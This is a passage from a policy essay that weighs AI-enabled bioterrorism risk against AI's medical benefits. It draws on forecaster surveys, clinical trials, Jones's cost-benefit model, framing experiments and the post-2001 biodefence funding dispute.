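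Reflection AI uses a different kind of threshold, rating a model's risk as "Limited" if releasing it would not materially add to what comparable open-weight models already make possible. It approved Beam on that basis, even though Beam ranked first among the 13 models on the test about human pathogens. This is partly reasonable, because withholding Beam would not have removed the other models. But if every developer compares its models with everyone else's, the whole field can gradually become more dangerous without any company crossing its own threshold.

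### What forecasters think the risk is

Nobody can calculate the chance of an attack from these trials, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028.

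| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition about AI | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4 percent |

The last row combines two safeguards. Companies keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against tricks for evading refusals, and the law requires DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk. Because the estimate does not separate the two, both defenders of restriction and people who prefer to concentrate on DNA sellers can cite it.

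The widely quoted rise in risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is best read as a rise from "well under 1 percent" to "perhaps a few times higher", because people find it hard to think consistently about such small probabilities. The experts, for example, put the risk slightly higher if a model passes a written test than if AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza, although the second would be a far greater change.

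AI had already matched a top team when the results came out, yet later estimates were not near 1.5 percent. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, beginning before the 153-person trial was published, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. This survey had different respondents and defined the event more broadly, as an outbreak that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Still, the earlier experts seem to have treated success on the test as a sign of much wider abilities that did not come with it.

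After respondents learned the trial's result, the median estimate among those who answered again fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and thirty did not change it. Respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent if a future trial were to find that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without.

Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate ones, so their figures are not estimates of terrorism alone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately models attacks by people acting alone. Its model starts with a 0.15 percent chance each year that such an attack causes an epidemic. That chance rises to 1 percent if AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack.

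The 153-person trial provides evidence on the first of those conditions. Four of 77 people succeeded in one group and five of 76 in the other, which puts a true increase of ten percentage points outside the 95 percent confidence interval. The tasks were also easier than making influenza. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not caused the increase that the calculation assumes, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work.

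Individual estimates varied very widely around the medians. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk for 2028 at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least a two-hundredfold difference. Anyone who weighs these probabilities against lives saved by medicine will get very different answers depending on whose estimate they use. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

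## How much medicine gains, and how to weigh it against a rare disaster

Most of the saved lives that people cite in this debate are forecasts. Medicine's benefits should still be easier to measure than the risk of an attack, because researchers can run trials and see who gets better. Trials so far show that AI can improve breast screening, that one drug for scarred lungs looks promising, and that a new psoriasis pill works well, though people disagree about how much AI contributed to the pill.

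### What trials have shown

The largest trial, MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to either AI-supported breast screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results.

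The researchers then counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called this a 12 percent reduction, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI was no more than 20 percent worse. The data fit anything from a 35 percent lower rate to an 18 percent higher one, so it narrowly succeeded.

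Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, without more false alarms. AI also cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to an earlier analysis cited in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial, so its funders had no AI product to sell. But the results do not include deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so it is not yet known how many lives AI screening saves.

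The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo along with their usual medicines. The amount of air they could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*).

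That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people and the trial was designed mainly to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* concludes that patients tolerated the drug, with rare side effects including liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a larger trial, in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Regulators usually base their approval decisions on phase 3 trials, which are large and come late in testing. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The results cannot arrive before late 2027.

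Another drug has already succeeded at that stage. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports on a phase 3 trial of zasocitinib, Takeda's daily pill for moderate to severe psoriasis, in 606 adults. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of those who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent of those who took a rival pill. No regulator has approved zasocitinib yet. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

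The trial is good evidence for the drug but weaker evidence for AI's value in drug development. An interview in Dermatology Times credits AI with a revolutionary role in developing the drug. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, traces it to physics-based simulations that began around 2016 and were aimed at a protein already known to be a good target. Counting zasocitinib as an AI success requires a broad definition of AI.

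AI-designed drugs also fail. IntuitionLabs lists a BenevolentAI drug that missed its goals in 2023 and says Exscientia quietly dropped the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Insilico Medicine itself wrote in *AI Meets IPF*, which accompanied the 2025 rentosertib results, that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

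AI may do more for medicine by helping ordinary researchers than by designing famous drugs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day.

However, discovery has not sped up as much as thinking has. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a September 2026 article about the survey, 44 percent of the scientists say their main bottleneck has moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent have a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Among those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its answers.

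Most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. The scientists surveyed estimated for themselves how much time AI saved them, and they came from online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot. These biases would probably exaggerate the time saved, but there is no obvious reason they would exaggerate the backlog.

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. In their survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But Liao and colleagues warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks stay slow.

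Robots could help with the experiments, but they won't be able to help with all of them soon. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Insilico's figures give a rough idea of how much these limits matter. The company says it takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, while the industry takes two and a half to four years. The saving is about one and a half to three years. If the candidate then spends the usual seven or eight years in trials and approval, AI has shortened the whole process by about 15 to 25 percent. A tool that also made candidates less likely to fail would be worth much more, but it would take years of trials to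 show that it did.

### Whether weapons face the same bottleneck

If slow laboratory work holds back attackers, it should hold back cures too. People who dismiss the danger because laboratory work is slow cannot also claim that a chatbot's refusals cause many deaths. It is also inconsistent to expect rapid cures while relying on slow laboratory work to stop a skilled attacker.

A person can escape this only by showing that medicines and weapons are held up by different things. To some extent they are.

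| Stage | A new medicine | A biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding something that works | Usually has to be new, because existing treatments fall short | Can be an agent that people already know |
| Laboratory work | Skilled staff work openly and can get help | Needs many of the same skills, but in secret and often with few people |
| Testing | Years of trials to show that it is safe and works | No regulator to satisfy, but an untested agent may fail |
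| Reaching people | Needs factories, doctors and someone to pay | A contagious agent spreads by itself, but a toxin does not |

The clearest difference between developing a drug and causing a biological disaster is that a drug must go through clinical trials, which take up most of its development time. Hands-on laboratory work is an obstacle to both. In the 153-person trial of novices, it stopped most participants, with or without AI.

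The balance depends on whether an attacker wants to copy a known agent or create a new one. Copying a known agent requires less discovery than developing a drug, and may require only the skill that AI could one day supply. Someone creating a new pathogen has to find out whether it works, much as a drug developer does with an untested molecule, but without volunteers or hospitals. The slowness of biology is therefore more reassuring about new pathogens than about known ones.

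This also gives policymakers a way to get more benefit without more danger. Faster clinical trials would help patients without helping attackers. Cheap laboratory robots would help both patients and attackers, so the same questions about access apply to them as to the AI models.

### A worked example

Even with poor data, a simple calculation can show what each side needs to believe. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them.

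Suppose new treatments would save 50,000 lives a year, which is about half a percent of the number of people who die of cancer. A restriction on AI delays all of these treatments by three months. Patients lose a quarter of a year's benefit, or 12,500 lives. In return, the restriction makes a biological disaster less likely. It breaks even when:

*reduction in probability = lives lost to the delay ÷ deaths in the disaster*

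The restriction has to lower the probability of the disaster by 0.125 percentage points (one chance in 800) if the disaster would kill 10 million people, and by 12.5 points (one chance in eight) if it would kill 100,000.

A real restriction would rarely delay all of the medical benefit. For example, if a chatbot's filter blocks biology questions, a drug company with its own design software can still use it. The next table therefore varies the share of the benefit delayed.

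| Share of benefit delayed | Lives lost | Break-even if 100,000 would die | Break-even if 10 million would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 12,500 | 12.5 points | 0.125 points |
| 10 percent | 1,250 | 1.25 points | 0.0125 points |
| 1 percent | 125 | 0.125 points | 0.00125 points |

These thresholds are useful only when compared with the actual risk. In the 2025 survey, the median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. If such an epidemic killed about 100,000, a restriction that eliminated this risk for a year would save 300 lives on average. It would be worthwhile only if it delayed less than 2.4 percent of the medical benefit.

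If an epidemic would kill 10 million people and its probability were the same, removing the whole risk for a year would save 30,000 lives on average. A restriction that removed half the risk would be worthwhile even if it delayed every treatment. One that removed a tenth of the risk would save 3,000 lives, and would be worthwhile only if it delayed less than about a quarter of the benefit. These estimates overstate the benefit of restriction, because an epidemic that kills 10 million is less likely than one that kills 100,000.

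How long the protection lasts also matters. A safety review that delays treatments once, by three months, does about ten times as much good if it then reduces the risk for ten years instead of one. Running a filter for longer doesn't improve the trade-off in this way, because it slows research for as long as it operates.

Because the inputs are multiplied or divided by one another, the most uncertain ones affect the answer most. The two disasters in the table differ a hundredfold in size. Forecasters disagree even more about the probability of a disaster, and no one has measured how much a given restriction would reduce it. Most arguments about restrictions depend on these inputs, and more medical research will not settle them.

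The share of the medical benefit that a restriction delays is easier to estimate, because laboratories can be asked whether they use a tool and what they would do without it. The people who design a restriction can also change this share more easily than the other inputs. If they redesign a rule so that it delays 1 percent of the benefit instead of 10 percent, with the same effect on attackers, the rule needs only a tenth of the reduction in risk to justify it.

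The more lives AI is expected to save through medicine, the more lives a delay would lose. If AI would save 5 million lives a year instead of 50,000, a three-month delay would lose 1.25 million. To save that many lives, a restriction meant to prevent a disaster that kills 10 million would have to lower the disaster's probability by 12.5 percentage points. People who share Amodei's hopes can therefore justify a restriction only if they think the danger is very large or the delay would be very short. But an AI that could do so much for medicine would probably also be more dangerous, so it would be a mistake to raise the estimate of its benefits without also raising the estimate of its danger.

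### What the sum leaves out

The example treats the size of the disaster as known, but the worst cases may matter more than all the others together. Suppose that 99 out of 100 biological disasters would kill 100,000 people and the last would kill a billion. The average is then about 10 million deaths, nearly all of them from the worst case. Someone who thinks that case is impossible will use the 100,000 column of the table, and someone who gives it a 1 percent chance will use the 10 million column. They cannot use a trial or the historical record to settle who is right. The economist Martin Weitzman argued similarly that a small chance of extreme warming can dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate change.

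The comparison also leaves out future generations. Someone who counts all the people who might live later may accept almost any delay in medical progress to prevent a pandemic that would end civilisation, but such a pandemic is far less likely than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

The sum also leaves out who would be harmed. A delay harms people who are already ill or soon will be, mostly in countries where new drugs arrive early. A pandemic could kill people anywhere, including in places that would have waited years for the drugs. Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the result. A treatment for lung fibrosis, which mainly affects older people, may add a few years to each patient's life, while a pandemic that kills children takes many decades from each child.

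The calculation is still useful because it forces people to say how many people they think would die because of a delay and how much they think the delay would improve safety. Both sides of the public debate often avoid giving these estimates.

### When longer lives justify a larger risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that an economics journal published the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the comparison more formally for AI as a whole. He asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept for the benefits AI might bring. The danger he considers is a superintelligent AI that turns against people, not bioweapons. But he finds that longer life justifies far more risk than greater wealth does, which bears directly on medicine.

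In the model, a society either uses AI or never does. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, incomes grow by 10 percent a year, but there is a single chance, at the start, that everyone dies. The society should use AI if that chance is below a cutoff:

*cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)*

Welfare here is the total well-being of everyone, now and later, with later years counting for less. The cutoff depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI reduces the death rate. In the last column below, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

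| How quickly extra income loses value | Highest acceptable risk with faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk with faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35 percent | 57.2 percent |
| Quickly | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| Very quickly | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Jones considers the lower two rows more plausible. In those rows, well-being has an upper limit no matter how rich people become, so even infinite income would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent. That limit does not apply to longer life, which Jones says comes in "the same units" as the risk of extinction because both concern the chance of being alive.

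Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate, which reduces the discount on future years. The model discounts each future year by 2 percent, half for the chance of dying and half for impatience, after an adjustment for births. At that rate, a steady stream of well-being is worth 50 times its yearly value. Halving the death rate cuts the discount to 1.5 percent and raises the stream's worth to about 67 times its yearly value. A society could then accept a 25 percent chance of losing the whole stream and still expect the same value as before, without counting any extra income.

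Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

### What Jones's model can and cannot support

Quoting the 29 percent figure to argue that biology research should run freely would be a misuse, because Jones assumes the halved death rate to see what follows from it, and nothing in the results from breast screening, lung fibrosis or psoriasis comes close. In a simpler version of the model, he tries two values for the yearly risk from AI, 1 and 2 percent, and calls them "completely made up". When extra income loses value slowly, the model implies that a society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three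 chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but should not use AI at all if it is 2 percent.

The model also compares having AI with never having it, whereas the restrictions in dispute mostly delay research. About 60 million people die each year, so halving the death rate would save around 30 million lives a year, and a three-month delay would mean 7.5 million more deaths. To make up for those deaths by preventing a disaster that kills 10 million, the delay would have to lower the disaster's probability by 75 percentage points, which no restriction could do. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, a reduction of about a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Even someone who accepts Jones's most optimistic assumptions about medicine could therefore support a short delay if it made extinction that much less likely.

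Jones acknowledges that investment in safety could lower the risk, so it may be best to delay AI until further improvement is impossible. He later addressed the cost of such investment in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025).

Tom Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to examine the choice to pause. He wrote it for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code had missed the best solution in some cases. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

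A more basic objection is that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones does this because each person faces the same risk either way, but he notes that many people feel the two are not equal, and that treating extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. The objection matters much less for most of the biological attacks that people fear, which would kill a small fraction of humanity. Weighing those attacks means comparing one group of deaths with another, mainly by how many people each would include and how likely each is.

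## Whether talk of catastrophe moves public opinion and research money

Talk of catastrophe could harm patients even if nobody restricted any AI models. People who hear a lot about engineered pandemics might come to distrust AI in hospitals, and funders might move money from treatments to defences. The closest evidence on opinion comes from experiments about AI in general, and the closest evidence on money comes from a dispute over anthrax research twenty years ago.

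### What frightening headlines do to readers

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and others complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in 2024 through three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems, such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

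The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers, in points on the scale given.

| Belief | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
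| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many would produce some apparent effects by chance, so they adjusted the results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the two effects in the top row of the table and the 0.18-point rise in February are clear. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not reliably make them worry less about immediate harms.

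One result does point towards distraction. In May, people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. But the larger June study found no such fall, and its published figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

None of this evidence shows how talk of catastrophe affects support for medical AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI rules and feelings towards AI, but did not ask whether people would accept AI in their own medical care. The headlines they used were also about AI escaping human control, not people using AI to make a pathogen.

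The experiments give weak support to the worry that talk of catastrophe damages patients' trust. That worry depends on fear spreading from one kind of AI to another, whereas Bender and Hanna's complaint depends on people having a limited amount of concern, which talk of catastrophe uses up. In February, the existential-risk headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which looks like fear spreading. The effect was smaller in June and no longer clear.

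The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's cautious summary of the finding, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are little exposure compared with three years of news, and the public does not set research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted. It considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

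*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues more confidently that talk of extinction does not distract from AI's immediate harms. It examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown as talk of extinction has increased. But interest in AI of every kind rose steeply in those years, so attention to immediate harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

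Researchers could test the effect on medicine directly by randomly assigning people to read news about chatbots and bioweapons, news about AI and cures, or news about something else. A month later, they would ask the same people whether they would take a drug that AI had helped to design or let software help read their scan. If 60 percent would normally agree, the researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 57 percent. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000 people in all. An ordinary opinion poll is a poor substitute because trust in medical AI can fall for other reasons, such as a chatbot's bad advice or an insurer's refusal to pay.

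### How the press covered medical AI before ChatGPT

Alarm can put people off medical AI only if it reaches them, and a few years ago most news about AI in diagnosis was positive. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, used Entman's four elements of a frame to analyse 136 items published between April 2019 and March 2020. Most were news articles, and the rest were press releases, blog posts and magazine pieces.

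All but one of the items mentioned benefits, and only nine mentioned any ethical, legal or social problem. The technology was presented as social progress in 131 items and as an economic opportunity in 59. Six contained some warning of science running out of control. In the typical story, a disease was killing people, doctors' methods were slow and subjective, and the new software was quick and objective. The people quoted often had a stake in the software.

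Frost and Carter collected these items more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the items don't show what people read in 2026. But the study shows that the press once covered medical AI with too little criticism, which fits the complaint of people who prioritize present harms better than the complaint about alarm. It also provides a baseline for applying the same method to articles from 2026, which would show whether stories about scans have become darker along with stories about viruses, or whether journalists still treat the two as separate subjects.

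Even a darker tone in news coverage would not prove that alarm about bioweapons caused it. Journalists have since had many faults in medical AI itself to report, and an article about a biased hospital program might give a patient good reason to be wary.

### The money that followed the anthrax letters

Fear of biological attack has moved research money before. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government put about $41 billion into civilian biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*. Much of the research money went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), particularly its institute for allergies and infectious diseases (NIAID), whose biodefence budget grew from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004.

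In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter of protest to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, helped organise it, and 758 microbiologists signed, as Miller reported in *Scientists*. The signatories compared the grants NIAID awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants to study harmless model microbes fell by 41 percent, from 490 to 289, and grants to study disease-causing microbes outside the biodefence programme fell by 27 percent, from 627 to 457.

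UCSF (2005), the San Francisco medical university where several signatories worked, reported their complaint that research on a handful of bioweapons agents was taking money from more important subjects, such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia. In *NIH scientists criticize agency*, Miller reported that 77 of the NIH's own scientists had soon joined the protest and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organisers.

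NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) rejected the complaint within two weeks. It argued mainly that the biodefence money was new. The Bush administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence, and if the NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have. On this account, other research lost nothing, and NIAID's non-biodefence budget had grown by more than half since 2000.

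Both sides had something at stake, since the signatories depended on NIH grants and NIAID was defending the largest increase in its history. NIAID's own figures still allow a partial check of each side's claims. The grants counted here are research project grants, and the 2005 numbers are estimates.

| Year | Biodefence budget | Rest of NIAID's budget | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
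| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

Money for non-biodefence research grew every year, so the funding for biodefence did not come from cuts to an existing budget. The number of non-biodefence grants still fell by about 6 percent between 2003 and 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs, and the average cost of these grants rose by about 16 percent in those two years. That was well above general inflation, so the grants must also have become larger.

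### Why the microbiologists may still have had a point

The letter's figures exaggerated the decline because they compared a full five years with four years and four months, a flaw that NIAID pointed out. Even if NIAID had kept awarding grants at the same rate, the shorter period would have produced a 13 percent drop. With this corrected, the decline is about 32 percent for model microbes and 16 percent for the other disease-causing microbes.

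NIAID also complained that the letter relied on only four of the panels that reviewed applications. The number of panels reviewing basic bacterial biology had grown from 21 to 30, so some of the missing grants had probably gone through other panels. And the signatories had searched a database for words in grant summaries, although a summary can mention plague even if the project has nothing to do with it.

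But NIAID's reply did not quite answer the complaint either. The "other grants" in its table cover AIDS, allergies, immunology and many other fields, so the category could grow while research on ordinary bacteria shrank. NIAID said that grants on the basic biology of bacteria had risen sharply once biodefence money arrived, but it did not separate biodefence grants from the rest, and the signatories were complaining about the difference between the two.

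The distinction between biodefence and public-health research is also blurred, since a new antibiotic helps tuberculosis patients whichever budget paid for it. Biodefence funds paid for part of the research on drug-resistant tuberculosis and on salmonella and shigella, which cause food poisoning and dysentery. All three were on the letter's own list of public-health priorities. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's spending on research outside its own laboratories rose by 105 percent for tuberculosis, 270 percent for salmonella and 560 percent for shigella. Some of that increase came from a general doubling of the NIH budget.

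Alarm about anthrax brought a good deal of money into infectious-disease research, some of it for ordinary diseases. But the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 after 2002. *Pathogen Security* warns that new security rules cannot be the only reason for the drop.

A stronger form of the complaint is that the government could have spent the money on other research. According to *Lung Infection*, the NIH spent $287 million on lung infections and $1.63 billion on biodefence in 2004. The paper argues that the largest shares of research money do not go to the heaviest burdens of disease or the greatest threats to public health. It also warns that such sums are "horribly inexact", which makes sense because a study of pneumonic plague could count under both headings. Still, the gap is too large for some miscounting to explain, and the comparison supports a fair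 criticism of the government's priorities. It does not show that lung research would have received the money if the anthrax letters had never been sent.

Slower growth in the NIH budget could also explain the microbiologists' troubles. Excluding biodefence, the budget grew by 15.1 percent in 2001 but only 1.8 percent in 2005. Scientists whose applications failed in 2005 could see biodefence laboratories hiring, and might have blamed them for a slowdown that affected every field. By then biodefence funding had nearly stopped growing too. In 2004, biodefence applications to NIAID succeeded only slightly more often than others, at 25.9 percent compared with 23.5 percent.

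No study seems to have separated these causes. Researchers could do so with the NIH's internal records, which include rejected applications and reviewers' scores. They would compare the chance of funding before and after 2003 for proposals on ordinary bacteria with equally good scores, and make the same comparison at an NIH institute that received little or no biodefence money, such as one that studies eye disease. An equal fall at both would mean that the general slowdown was to blame, while a larger fall for bacteria would mean that biodefence probably did displace other research. The researchers would also need to count scientists who switched fields, because the letter's complaint was that people as well as money were leaving ordinary microbiology. NIAID did not deny that some had moved, and thought the field would benefit.

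The precedent is also a limited guide to AI because Congress was responding to an attack that had killed five people, whereas AI has so far prompted only warnings. Warnings probably affect funding much less, if at all.

### Funders that pay for both

Medicine and biosecurity now share some funders, so they can compete directly for money. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, describes a single $25 billion commitment to both curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from AI's risks. The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion in the following year on curing diseases, AI resilience, jobs and community projects.

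Disease research has benefited from the arrangement so far. In April 2026 the foundation announced $100 million for its life sciences programme, which began with Alzheimer's disease. In September it added more than $125 million for open scientific data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). One project will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. Another will try to obtain and publish the files of failed drug programmes, which companies normally keep private. The largest award reported in the news is $40 million to a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina for data to improve personalised cancer vaccines (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026).

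Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people, but he did not give biosecurity's share. Even if biosecurity had received all the money, the grants for disease would have been larger.

These grants also partly answer Lu and Lewis's complaint that preoccupation with risk keeps funders from asking which benefits the market will fail to deliver. Mahajan and Trefethen ask almost that question, and justify their programme by pointing out that some valuable data may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for it. The foundation isn't a neutral judge of what medicine needs, since better data would also make OpenAI's products more useful to drug companies. But it does pay for cancer research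 while talking about engineered pandemics.

The British government likewise funds biosecurity and medical research together. In October 2026 it promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The lab's first tasks are to find new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The medicines regulator will also work with it on how to regulate drugs designed by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million between them, in computing credits, access to models and technical help rather than cash. The government did not say over what period it would spend its £100 million.

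That money is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The projects it funds therefore probably competed most closely with other security projects. Part of the money will go on vaccines that the health service might use, so if worry about AI bioweapons helped to secure the funding, that worry may also benefit patients.

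The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* invites start-ups that could shorten hospital waiting lists and others that could strengthen national security, so health and security projects compete for the same money. A judge who had just read about engineered pandemics might well choose different companies from one who had not.

Many grants specifically for biosecurity are far smaller. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* offered up to £2 million in April 2026 for ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a $3.4 million grant to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how well AI test scores track what people can do in a real laboratory. The University of North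 Carolina's cancer grant is nearly twelve times the size of the Hewlett grant.

These announcements are examples rather than national totals, and they leave out what drug companies and investors spend on medical AI. They also don't show what the funders would have supported if nobody had warned about bioweapons. An experiment with people who award grants could help answer that question. Half would read a briefing on AI and engineered pandemics, and half would read one of the same length on AI and cures. Everyone would divide a fixed sum between biosecurity and medicine, then say how large the sum should be. If the pandemic briefing raised biosecurity's share but not the total, it would be shifting money away from medicine. If it also raised the total enough, medicine could receive a smaller share without losing money.

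### Cuts that reach both

Much larger forces than the tone of the AI debate affect American public research. Early in 2026, staff at NIAID were told to delete the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Staff members who spoke anonymously to *Nature* expected both subjects to lose priority in a reorganisation. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget, or around $2.2 billion, pays for research on dangerous pathogens and other threats. This is more than 600 times the Hewlett grant.

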